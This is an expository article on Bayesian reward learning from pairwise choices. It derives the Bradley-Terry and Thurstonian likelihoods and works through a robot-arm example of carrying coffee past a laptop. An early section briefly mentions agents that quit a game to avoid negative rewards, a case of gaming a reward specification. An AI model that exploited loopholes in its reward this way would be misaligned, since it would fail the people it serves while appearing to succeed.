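# Bayesian Reward Learning from Pairwise Choices: The Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian Likelihoods

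## Learning a reward function from someone's choices

Bayesian reward learning from pairwise choices lets a robot, or any other program that acts for someone, learn what that person wants. The robot shows the person two possible behaviours, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update a probability distribution over reward functions. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, which is higher for behaviours the person likes more. The robot cannot observe this function directly, so it has to infer it from the person's choices, and that requires an assumption about how reliably people choose what they prefer. The two standard assumptions are the Bradley-Terry model, which describes people's unreliability with a logistic curve, and the Thurstonian model, which describes it with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise.

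Both models predate preference-based reinforcement learning by decades. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment in 1927 as a way to place things that can't be measured directly, such as attitudes, on a scale by having people compare them in pairs. Ernst Zermelo described a model for ranking chess players from incomplete tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed an equivalent one, now called the Bradley-Terry model, in 1952. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, in which a program learns how to act from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Bayesian treatments followed in 2012. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli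 modelled an expert who watches two short runs from the same starting state and says which is better. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) needed only a couple of dozen rankings to reach competent behaviour on two simulated test problems. The approach is still in use. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car that updates its passenger's preference weights from binary comparisons, which it derives from the passenger's measured emotional response to each stretch of driving.

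### Why ask for choices

Writing the reward function by hand, the obvious alternative, often goes wrong. Success is hard to define formally in a household or on a busy street, and a learning program will exploit any loophole in the definition. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided negative rewards.

Another option is to have the person demonstrate the task and infer the reward from the demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This assumes that people can demonstrate the task nearly as well as it can be done. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt that. Robot arms have many joints and are awkward to steer by remote control, and good demonstrations can require expertise. People also have habits they would not want a machine to copy. There is evidence that people want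 an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, in which case even a perfect recording of their driving would teach the car the wrong behaviour. Some tasks can hardly be demonstrated at all. Akrour and colleagues considered robot swarms, where the desired behaviour exists only at the level of the whole swarm. An expert can't easily demonstrate that behaviour or specify a reward for each robot, but can still watch two runs and say which looked better.

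To score one path 7 out of 10 and another 6, a person needs a scale and has to apply it consistently across paths and from day to day. They can choose between the two paths just by deciding which they prefer.

Answering pairwise queries is less physically demanding than correcting a robot arm by hand, but there is little evidence that it takes less mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload questionnaires from twelve people who answered pairwise queries with those of twelve people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot arm by physically moving it. Average ratings of physical demand were 3.8 for choices and 31.7 for physical corrections, a large but unsurprising gap. Overall workload was 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for corrections, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Without the physical item, the scores were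 even closer, at 20.1 and 22.7.

Each choice, however, provides less information than a demonstration. A demonstration contains an action at every time step, while an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit. A robot that learns from choices therefore has to make good use of each answer.

### The cup and the laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Roboticists often use scenes like this. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm brings a mug down to a table while a person sits nearby and can push the arm onto a better course. In one of the simulations by Merker and colleagues, a cup travels near a laptop and a person, and four properties of its path matter: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

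Two properties, speed and clearance (distance from the laptop), are enough to show how the method works. The robot can go straight past the laptop (option A) or take the long way round (option B). Each option is a trajectory, a short sequence of states and actions. Its measured properties are called features, and they form a vector ψ. Here, both features range from 0 to 1.

The user's reward for an option is w·ψ, a weighted sum of the option's features. The vector w contains one weight for speed and one for clearance. The robot doesn't know w, and its whole task is to estimate it. The table compares a user who cares more about the laptop, w = (1, 2), with one who is in a hurry, w = (2, 1).

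| | Speed | Clearance | Reward if w = (1, 2) | Reward if w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, straight past | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Option B, long way round | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| A minus B | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The pair of options that the robot shows is a query. The user's answer depends on the reward difference Δ, which is the reward of A minus the reward of B. In this query Δ = 0.4·w₁ − 0.6·w₂, where w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on clearance. Option A has the higher reward exactly when w₁ is more than 1.5 times w₂, and the user's answer is evidence only about how these two weights compare. Anything the two options have in common cancels out of Δ, so if both paths kept the same distance from the laptop, the robot would learn nothing about how much the user worries about coffee on the keyboard. For the same reason, choices can't determine the absolute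 level of reward, since adding 10 to the reward of every path would leave every choice the same.

Both the linear form and the list of features limit which rewards the model can represent. If the user minds the noise of the motor and ψ has no entry for noise, no setting of w can express that preference. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested how much a hand-written list misses. They asked 15 licensed drivers to choose between simulated driving paths, and described each path with four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. When they let a neural network learn one extra feature from each driver's answers, predictions of that driver's other choices improved for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%.

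### Bayes' rule for one choice

Before the first query the robot has a prior, p(w), a probability distribution that says how plausible each setting of the weights is. It also needs a likelihood, P(A chosen | w), the probability that a user with weights w would pick A from this query. Once the user has picked A, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | A chosen) = P(A chosen | w) · p(w) / P(A chosen)

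The new plausibility of a setting w of the weights is its old plausibility times the probability that a user with those weights would choose A, divided by P(A chosen). This constant is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and it makes the new plausibilities total one. It is the same for every w, so most papers drop it and write "proportional to". If the user picks B, the likelihood is 1 − P(A chosen | w) and the update has the same form.

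The posterior becomes the prior for the next query. After many queries, the result is the original prior times the likelihoods of all the answers, in any order. This assumes, as Bıyık states explicitly, that each answer depends only on the current query and on w. A user who grows tired, or who picks B because the last three answers were all A, violates this assumption, as does a user whose taste changes along the way. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* therefore assumes that the passenger's preference stays fixed during each learning experiment.

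Katz and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which treats all weights in the allowed range as equally plausible. A robot that has already seen demonstrations can base its prior on them, but the prior will then reflect their mistakes too. Merker and colleagues kept what the demonstrations showed about features the person had attended to, and made the prior flat on features the person had neglected. In simulation, this corrected prior beat the uncorrected one by 13.0% after five queries and by 11.3% after ten, on a measure of how good the robot's top-ranked paths were. The simulated users had no human quirks, which makes any method of this kind look better than it would with real people. But the corrected prior also helped significantly in a study with twelve people, although the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected.

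### Why the likelihood has to allow for mistakes

The simplest likelihood assumes that people always pick the option with the higher reward, so P(A chosen | w) is 1 when Δ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each answer divides the space of weights in two and eliminates one part. Akrour and colleagues call the set of weights consistent with every answer the version space. If people never made mistakes, this would be a very efficient way to learn.

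But people make mistakes. Suppose the user with w = (1, 2), who prefers the long way round, taps A by accident. Under error-free choice, a user with those weights has probability 0 of picking A, so Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of (1, 2) by 0. Later updates only multiply this 0 by other numbers, so the true weights stay ruled out however many careful answers follow. The robot may not detect the error, because other weights still fit all the answers so far. If the answers eventually contradict each other, no weights fit them all, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

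This can happen even with a careful user. Someone who gets 1% of answers wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred queries, the number Katz and colleagues asked each driver to learn that driver's preferences.

One repair is to assume a fixed error rate, say 5%, on every query. That gets rid of the zeros, but it treats a near tie and an obvious case alike, and it seems likely that people go wrong more often when two paths are almost equally good. The two standard likelihoods build this in. Each passes the reward difference through a link function, an S-shaped curve that turns Δ into a probability. The curves are

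- logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and
- Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The Bradley-Terry model sets P(A chosen) = logistic(βΔ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's and β, the choice precision, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The Thurstonian model sets P(A chosen) = Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and s is the standard deviation of the noise in how the person perceives each option's reward. In both models, the probability is one half at Δ = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 as Δ becomes very negative or very positive. It never reaches either limit, so no finite number of answers can completely rule out any value of the reward parameters w.

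### A whole distribution or a single best guess

Most reward learning in use today does not compute a posterior. When companies train language models on human preferences, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score. The usual method, described by Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjusts the network to maximize the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices, which produces a single best-fitting reward function. For a linear reward, this amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This method uses the same likelihood as the Bayesian one, but it has no prior and keeps no record of how many other reward functions fit almost as well.

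That omission matters a lot when there are few answers. Suppose the user has answered one query and picked B. Moving w further in the direction (−0.4, 0.6) keeps lowering Δ, which keeps raising the likelihood of that answer, so there is no best fit. Capping the length of w at 1 gives a best fit of roughly (−0.55, 0.83). This would mean the user dislikes speed, but their answer doesn't show that. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the posterior density at (0.6, 0.8), which represents a user who likes both speed and clearance, is still 83% of the density at the best fit. The posterior shifts only slightly away from users who like speed, which is about as much as one answer can justify.

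With a linear reward, a robot needs only the posterior mean of the weights, not the full distribution, to choose the path with the highest average reward, because a path's average reward over the posterior equals its reward under the mean weights. The car in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* uses the posterior mean this way when it drives.

The spread also supports two kinds of reasoning that a single best guess can't. The robot can look for a query on which the weights that are still plausible predict different choices. It can also detect that a path with a high average score passes two centimetres from the laptop and would be terrible for a user whose weights it has not yet ruled out.

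Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning becomes computationally infeasible as the number of parameters grows. In practice, this limits it to simple reward functions and makes a full posterior over a large neural network very hard to compute. Developers of language models can also collect far more comparisons than any one person would answer. With more data, the reward functions that remain plausible differ less from the best guess, at least for the kinds of response the data cover. By contrast, a household robot has only a handful of weights to learn, and its owner may tolerate only ten questions.

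## The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The Bradley-Terry model began as a formula about strengths. Every option gets a positive number, its strength p, and the probability that a person picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A chosen) = p_A/(p_A + p_B)

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item three times as strong as another is chosen over it three times in four on average. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley called the reasoning behind the 1952 model heuristic. When there are only two items, a taster's choices resemble flips of a biased coin, and the two probabilities can serve as measures of how good the items are. Bradley and Terry extended this to longer lists by giving each item one strength and using it in all of that item's comparisons. Statisticians have since found many other ways to derive the same formula, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton,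 Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about 25 of them.

### From strengths to reward differences

A strength has to be positive, but a reward can be any number. The exponential function turns one into the other. Set p_A = e^(βR_A), where R_A is the reward of A and β is a positive constant, do the same for B, and divide top and bottom by e^(βR_A):

P(A chosen) = e^(βR_A)/(e^(βR_A) + e^(βR_B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B))) = logistic(βΔ)

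The odds of choosing A over B, P(A chosen)/P(B chosen), are then e^(βΔ). The log-odds are therefore βΔ, which is proportional to the reward difference Δ.

Writing strengths as exponentials of rewards adds no assumption when the items are unrelated, because the logarithm of any positive strength can serve as a reward. Setting the reward to w·ψ adds the assumption that the logarithm of each option's strength is a weighted sum of its features. Statisticians also use this version, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bradley Terry model* credits to A. Springall. It is useful in robotics because a robot can predict a choice between two paths that nobody has compared, as long as it can measure their features, whereas the original model needs a separate strength for every path.

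### Choice precision

The table shows how the choice precision β affects the probability of choosing the straight path past the laptop (A) over the long way round (B), for the two users from the earlier example.

| β | User who cares more about the laptop, Δ = −0.8 | User in a hurry, Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 55% |
| 3 | 8% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 88% |
| ∞ | 0% | 100% |

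At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β goes to infinity, the curve approaches a step and the modeled probability of a mistake goes to zero, which brings back the problem that a single mistake permanently rules out the true weights. For values in between, mistakes are most likely when the two options are nearly equal. With β = 10, the user who cares about the laptop makes a mistake on this query about 0.03% of the time, while the user in a hurry, for whom the two paths are nearly equal, makes one 12% of the time.

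Researchers often call someone who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), with T the temperature in suitable units. Replacing negative energy with reward and 1/T with β gives the formula for choices. Choices approach random as the temperature rises, while at low temperatures the person almost always picks the best option. The terminology can be confusing because *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) calls β itself a temperature parameter, although a higher β means less randomness.

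Choices can't determine β and the length of w separately, because only their product enters the formula. A user with β = 2 and w = (1, 2) behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and w = (2, 4). The robot therefore has to fix either β or the length of w by convention. It can set β to 1 and let longer weight vectors represent more reliable people, or it can fix the length and treat β as a separate quantity. Bıyık and colleagues drew their simulated users' weights from vectors of length 1 and left β out of their main formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

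A value of β is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features. If the robot measured clearance in centimetres instead of metres and kept the same w, every difference in clearance would count a hundred times as much. Bıyık and colleagues therefore rescaled each feature to have the same variance under random actions. Error rates can be easier to think about than β. If the user with w = (1, 2) picks the long way round 90% of the time, then β = ln(9)/0.8, or about 2.7.

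### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the formula from a condition on how choices change when a menu shrinks. Let P_T(i) be the probability that a person picks option i from a full menu T. Luce's choice axiom states that for any smaller menu S taken from T,

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all options k in S)

Under the axiom, removing some options raises the probabilities of the remaining ones by the same factor. Suppose the robot offers three paths, and the user picks the straight one 20% of the time, the long way round 60% and a path over the top of the laptop 20%. If the path over the laptop becomes unavailable, the probability of the straight path rises to 20/80, or 25%, and that of the long way to 75%, so the long way is still three times as likely as the straight path.

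If we define each option's strength as its probability of being chosen from the full menu, p_i = P_T(i), and let S contain only A and B, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula, P(A chosen) = p_A/(p_A + p_B). Multiplying all the strengths by the same constant doesn't change this probability, because the constant cancels. For larger menus, the probability of choosing option i is p_i divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options available. Setting p_i = e^(βR_i) turns this into the softmax formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for queries with any number of paths.

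### A derivation from Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom restricts how often people choose each option but doesn't specify how they arrive at a choice. Random utility models describe this process by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. Thurstone, who had the idea first, used Gaussian noise. Gumbel noise gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

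The Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, is best known as a model of extremes, such as the highest river level in a year. Its right tail is longer than its left. The derivation assumes that the noise ε on each option is independent and follows this distribution, with P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−βx)).

1. The perceived reward of A is R_A + ε_A. The probability that it falls below x is F_A(x) = exp(−p_A·e^(−βx)), where p_A = e^(βR_A) as before.
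2. Differentiating gives its density, f_A(x) = β·p_A·e^(−βx)·exp(−p_A·e^(−βx)).
3. The person picks A if A's perceived reward lands at some x and B's falls below it. Adding up over all x, P(A chosen) = ∫ f_A(x)·F_B(x) dx = ∫ β·p_A·e^(−βx)·exp(−(p_A + p_B)·e^(−βx)) dx.
4. The expression under the last integral equals p_A/(p_A + p_B) times the derivative of exp(−(p_A + p_B)·e^(−βx)). That exponential rises from 0 to 1 as x runs from −∞ to ∞, so the integral is p_A/(p_A + p_B), which is logistic(βΔ).

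Here the standard deviation of each option's noise is π/(β√6), or about 1.28/β, so halving β doubles it. The noise has a nonzero mean, but the mean is the same for both options, so it cancels when they are compared.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why perception might have Gumbel noise. If a sensation results from many small stimuli and the person registers their average, the noise is Gaussian. If the person instead registers the largest one, the noise is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. People might judge the loudness of a tone by taking a maximum, but it is hard to see why they would judge a robot's path that way.

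### What the formula implies about the noise

A robot that asks only pairwise questions doesn't need the noise to be Gumbel. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) worked out what can be inferred about the noise from Bradley-Terry choices. He assumed that each option's noise is independent and has the same distribution, and that the difference between two noises has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

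For pairs, such a model is equivalent to Bradley-Terry if and only if the difference between the two noises has the logistic distribution function 1/(1 + e^(−ax)) for some positive a. Yellott credits this result to Adams and Messick. Gumbel noise meets the condition, and so does its mirror image, which has its long tail on the left. Other distributions also meet it, including one that takes at least a page to write down and that Yellott considers an unappealing basis for a theory of choice.

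With three or more options, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's formula for choices from every pair and every set of three. For options with strengths 2, 1 and 1, both Gumbel noise and its mirror image imply that the strongest option beats either of the others two times in three, so no number of pairwise choices could distinguish them. When the person chooses from all three, Gumbel noise gives the strongest option a probability of 2/4, or 50%, while the mirror image gives it 8/15, or 53%.

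The result depends on independent noise. If a user's good mood raised the perceived reward of every path by the same random amount, that amount would cancel from every choice and be undetectable in the data. Choices from pairs and triples are also enough to identify other familiar kinds of noise, including Gaussian. Yellott conjectured in 1977 that this was true of every noise distribution in this class of models, but *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reported pairs of unusual distributions that choices among three options cannot distinguish.

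### Log-odds add along a chain

The log-odds of A over B are β(R_A − R_B), and the log-odds of B over C are β(R_B − R_C). When these are added, R_B cancels, leaving β(R_A − R_C), the log-odds of A over C. This means the odds multiply. If someone prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1 and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of about 86%.

Conversely, if odds multiply along every chain, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Any option can serve as a reference, with every other option's strength defined as its odds against the reference. The odds of A over B are then the odds of A over the reference times the odds of the reference over B, which is p_A/p_B.

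This makes the assumption testable, because the model predicts one pair's result from the results of other pairs. In Bradley's example, a taste test produced 372 comparisons among four variants of a product. Tasters preferred variant 2 to variant 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and variant 3 to variant 1 in 39 of 54. Multiplying the odds predicts that tasters will prefer variant 2 to variant 1 about 88% of the time. In direct comparisons, they preferred variant 2 in 112 of 140, or 80%.

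Bradley tested whether gaps like this are larger than chance would produce by comparing the fitted model, which has one strength per variant, with an unrestricted model that has a separate probability for every pair. The misfit was 2.02 on a chi-square scale with two degrees of freedom. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, chance would produce a misfit at least that large about 36% of the time, so the data give no reason to reject it. But with so few comparisons per pair, the test would have detected only a large violation. Bradley also reports that the model usually fitted well in many years of food and consumer testing.

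A household robot can hardly run this test on its owner, because the test needs many answers to the same few queries, and a robot limited to ten questions would ask ten different ones. In practice, it has to assume that log-odds are additive. This assumption is specific to the logistic curve, since with Gaussian noise a different function of the probabilities adds up along the chain.

### What the model assumes about pairs

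Besides additivity, which concerns the shape of the curve, the model makes assumptions shared by any likelihood that depends only on a reward difference.

One assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is that a single number per option explains all the choices. Ten paths form 45 pairs, so a description with no assumptions needs 45 probabilities, while Bradley-Terry derives them all from nine free numbers (the tenth is redundant because only differences count). A linear reward with two features needs only two numbers. These restrictions rule out some patterns of choice. If a person picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, the model requires them to pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can represent circular preferences,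 as in rock-paper-scissors.

Mixing the answers of several people can also break this assumption. Bradley gives an example from the 1952 paper, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each judge's comparisons. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 once, and the second preferred it seven times. The pooled answers showed no clear difference between the diets, but a test for disagreement between the judges gave a result that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. A robot that takes orders from a whole household could likewise pool their preferences and settle on a compromise that suits none of them.

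Another assumption is that only Δ affects how the user answers a query. For the user in a hurry, with w = (2, 1), the choice between the straight path and the long way round has Δ = 0.2. So does a choice between two paths with equal clearance, one of which is faster by 0.1. The model gives both queries the same error rate, although the second seems much easier because it involves no trade-off.

Because the likelihood depends only on Δ, it also can't represent a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. Bradley describes a simple fix that multiplies the strength of the first option by a constant θ. In terms of rewards, this adds ln θ to βΔ whenever A comes first. The fix introduces one more parameter, which the robot can learn only if it varies the order of the options.

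Finally, the answers have to be independent of each other once w is known.

### What only larger menus assume

Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is probably the target of the best-known objection to the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. The objection does not apply when every query is a pair, because there is never a third option to add or remove.

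Suppose a user is indifferent between the straight path and the long way round and picks each half the time. The robot then adds a third path, identical to the long way except for a one-centimetre shift. All three have the same strength, so Luce's formula gives each a probability of one third, and the straight path falls from 50% to 33%. A real user would surely treat the two long paths as one option and still go straight about half the time. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, and Fang and colleagues mention it as a standard criticism. It arises because the model gives two nearly identical paths independent noise. If the robot shows the three paths in pairs instead, the model gives each path in a pair a 50% chance, which is sensible.

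Rankings raise a different problem. A person can rank three paths by picking the best and then the better of the remaining two, or by picking the worst first. One would expect a given ranking to be equally likely either way, but if Luce's axiom holds for both procedures, this happens only when the person is indifferent among all three paths. The practical effect is small, since Yellott found in a computer search that the two probabilities never differed by more than 0.05. The problem doesn't arise for pairs, because naming the worse path also names the better one.

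### Allowing "about equal" as an answer

Forcing a choice between two paths that look the same produces an answer that is close to a coin flip. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the user answer "about equal" as well. They add a threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive:

- P(A chosen) = logistic(βΔ − δ)
- P(B chosen) = logistic(−βΔ − δ)
- P("about equal") = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A chosen) · P(B chosen)

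The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting δ = 0 restores the ordinary model. In random utility terms, the person picks a path only if its perceived reward, multiplied by β, exceeds the other's by more than δ, and reports a tie if neither path meets this condition. The formula predates its use in robotics. Bradley attributes it to Rao and Kupper, who published it in 1967 with a parameter equal to e^δ.

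For the user with w = (1, 2), Δ = −0.8. With β = 1 and the threshold δ = 1 that Bıyık and colleagues used in their experiments, this user picks the straight path 14% of the time, picks the long way 45% of the time, and answers "about equal" 41% of the time. Without the "about equal" option, the same user would pick the straight path, which is the wrong one, 31% of the time. Wrong choices drop partly because the user chooses a path less often, and partly because the remaining choices are more reliable. When the user does choose a path, it is the right one 76% of the time instead of 69%.

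A tie is also informative because the probability of "about equal" is highest when Δ = 0. In this query, a tie makes weights near w₁ = 1.5·w₂ more plausible and weights far from that ratio less plausible.

In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that the extra option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, which is expected because the simulated users followed the formula. People may have different thresholds, but the robot can learn δ along with w.

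In 1970, Davidson proposed an alternative that makes the probability of a tie proportional to √(p_A·p_B) and leaves the odds between A and B at p_A/p_B, as Luce's axiom requires. Rao and Kupper's model changes those odds. In this example, it raises the odds in favour of the long way from 2.2:1 to 3.2:1. According to Bradley, the two models give very similar results in practice, and choosing between them is a matter of intuitive appeal.

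## The Thurstonian likelihood

People who compare the same two things repeatedly, such as two handwriting samples, may prefer the first on one occasion and the second on another. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone explained this by assuming that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the worse sample makes an unusually good impression, or the better one an unusually poor one, the person may pick the worse sample, even confidently.

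Thurstone called the impression a "discriminal process", a deliberately vague term, because the argument works whether the process is mental or physiological. The spread of a sample's impressions, its "discriminal dispersion", is larger for samples that are hard to judge, such as beautiful but unusual handwriting or a text in German script. For a robot's paths, the average impression of option A is its reward R_A, and the spread is the standard deviation s_A of the noise around that reward.

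### From two impressions to a probability

Thurstone's model is a random utility model with Gaussian noise, where the derivation of Bradley-Terry used Gumbel noise. The general formula takes four steps.

1. The person's impressions are R_A + ε_A and R_B + ε_B. The two noise terms are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations s_A and s_B, and correlation ρ.
2. The person picks A if R_A + ε_A is greater than R_B + ε_B, or equivalently if ε_B − ε_A is less than Δ, the reward difference R_A − R_B.
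3. The difference ε_B − ε_A is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into a standard normal variable, so

P(A chosen) = Φ(Δ/√(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B))

Thurstone used the formula in reverse, solving for the distance between two samples from how often people preferred one to the other. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, then Δ is 0.674 times the standard deviation of the noise difference, because Φ(0.674) = 0.75.

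Thurstone justified the Gaussian shape in two ways. *Psychophysical Analysis* treats it as a hypothesis, and reports that it was roughly right in most of his experiments but failed for certain stimuli. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) makes it part of the definition of the scale. Nobody can measure the excellence of handwriting independently, so a psychologist is free to space the scale so that impressions of one sample follow a normal curve. Experiments still have to test whether the same spacing works for the other samples. For a robot with a linear reward, Gaussian noise is an assumption that could be wrong, because w·ψ already ties the scale to measured features such as speed and clearance, which leaves less freedom to adjust it.

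### The five cases

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* lists five cases, which make progressively stronger assumptions.

| Case | Assumptions | Standard deviation of the noise difference |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times | √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B) |
| II | Many people judge each pair once, and their impressions of each option are normally distributed | The same |
| III | The noise on the two options is also uncorrelated | √(s_A² + s_B²) |
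| IV | The standard deviations are also similar | About (s_A + s_B)/√2 |
| V | The standard deviations are equal | √2·s |

Case V gives the form that most people now mean by the Thurstonian model:

P(A chosen) = Φ(Δ/(√2·s))

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent noise terms, each with variance s², has variance 2s². As with β in the Bradley-Terry model, choices reveal only the ratio of Δ to s, so the robot has to fix either s or the length of w by convention.

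Some authors set √2·s to 1 and leave it out. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) does this when analyzing the preferences of 303 Vienna students among six European business schools. The fitted scores are 0.982 for London, 0.561 for Paris and 0 for Stockholm. The model predicts that students prefer London to Paris with probability Φ(0.421), or 66%, and London to Stockholm with probability Φ(0.982), or 84%. If each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each school, the actual figures were 66% and 86%.

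In Case V, Φ⁻¹(P), the point at which Φ reaches the choice probability P, adds up along a chain of options. If someone prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the two values of 0.674 add up to 1.349, so the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 91% of the time.

Thurstone described Case V as suitable for rather coarse measurement, warned against assuming equal noise without a test, and expected Case IV to be more useful. His proposed test uses two reference options, a and b. For every other option k, the experimenter applies Φ⁻¹ to the proportion of choices of k over a and to the proportion of choices of k over b, then plots one result against the other. If the noise is Gaussian and equal for all options, the points lie on a straight line with slope one. Like the test of the Bradley-Terry model, this test needs more answers per pair than a household robot can collect.

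### When some options are harder to judge

For the user with w = (1, 2), Δ is −0.8, so picking the straight path (A) over the long way round (B) is a mistake. The table shows how often the user makes this mistake under different kinds of noise.

| Noise | s_A | s_B | ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | P(A chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent (Case V) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 13% |
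| B is harder to judge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.12 | 24% |
| Positive correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Negative correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 18% |

The long way round could be harder to judge because there is more to watch. If the robot assumes Case V with s = 0.5 when the second row is true, it will attribute the extra mistakes to a smaller reward difference. After many answers to this query, it would estimate Δ as about −0.5 instead of −0.8. If the third row is true, it would make the opposite error and estimate −1.1.

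In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three handwriting samples. Samples B and C are equally good on average, and both are better than A, but C is much harder to judge. Judges might prefer B to A 90% or 95% of the time but C to A only 70% or 80% of the time. Neither Case V nor the Bradley-Terry model allows this pattern. Judges pick C over B half the time and B over A at least 90% of the time, so both models imply they would pick C over A at least 90% of the time too. In another of Thurstone's examples, one gap in quality is 1.5 times as wide as another, yet judges notice both 71% of the time, because the samples on either side of the wider gap are harder to judge.

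Unequal noise still can't produce circular preferences, because the option with the higher average reward is chosen more than half the time whatever the values of s_A, s_B and ρ.

The noise may also change during a session. Thurstone thought that practice probably makes impressions less variable without changing their average. If so, a robot that keeps s fixed would underestimate how reliable the user's later answers are.

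### Why similar options may share their noise

Thurstone gave two reasons why noise might be correlated. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast has the opposite effect, since an unusually fine sample can make the one next to it look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to matter less for complex things like handwriting than for lifted weights or shades of grey.

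A mood that affects every option equally does not invalidate Case V. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V needs only equal correlations, not zero ones. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the noise difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ) for every pair, so the formula is that of Case V with a smaller s. Mosteller thought this greatly eased the conditions, because it is hard to imagine statements about the same attitude that all produce uncorrelated impressions.

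The correlation matters when it varies from pair to pair. It is likely to be higher for similar options, partly because a person's priorities can shift from moment to moment. Suppose the user in a hurry has weights of (2, 1) on average, but at each query both weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. The noise on each path then depends on its features, so paths with similar features receive similar noise.

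For the straight path and the long way round, this gives a correlation of 0.70. The reward difference is 0.2, and the user picks the straight path 76% of the time. The earlier pair of paths with equal clearance, one faster by 0.1, has the same reward difference. But if their clearance is 0.8 and their speeds are 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation is above 0.99 and the user picks the faster path almost every time. A shift in priorities can change which path is better in the first query, while in the second the faster path stays better as long as the user likes speed at all. Case V and Bradley-Terry both give the two queries the same choice probability because they only use the reward difference.

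Shifting priorities can't be the only source of noise, though. If they were, the user would be just as reliable when the speeds differed by an imperceptible 0.001. A realistic model would also need some independent noise for each path.

### What pairwise choices can't reveal

Some properties of the noise do not affect choices. Cattelan gives an example with three options, whose noise is independent with variance 1 in one version, and has variances 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 with two of the three pairs correlated in the other. The differences between the options' noise terms have the same joint distribution in both versions. The ambiguity is therefore harmless, because both versions predict the same choice probabilities for every menu.

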